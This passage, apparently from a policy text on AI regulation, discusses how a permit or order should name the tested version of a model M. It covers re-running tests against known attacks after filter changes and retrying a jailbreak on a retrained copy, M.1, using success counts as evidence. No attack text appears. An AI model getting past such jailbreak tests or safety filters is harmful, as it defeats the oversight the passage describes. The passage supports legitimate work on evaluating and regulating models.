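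| Uplift study | M changes, or people get better at using such models | Run a large trial periodically, with quicker tests in between |
| Comparison with N | A competitor releases or withdraws a model | Test what is on sale now |
| Incident rate | M reaches a different group of customers | Count again for the new group |

A permit should therefore identify the version of M that the agency tested. It could let the developer change M's filters freely but still require the developer to test M against a short set of known attacks after every change. Those tests might take an afternoon. The developer would have to repeat the full tests only after retraining M or giving it a powerful new tool.

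An order against M has the opposite problem. If it covers only one exact version, the developer can retrain M slightly and sell the result as M.1. The agency could write the order to cover close copies, then try the jailbreak on M.1. If the jailbreak works in about 14 of 40 attempts, much of the evidence against M still applies. If it never works in 40 attempts, M.1's true failure rate could still be as high as 7.5 percent, but an agency with the burden of proof would need new evidence to keep M.1 off the market.
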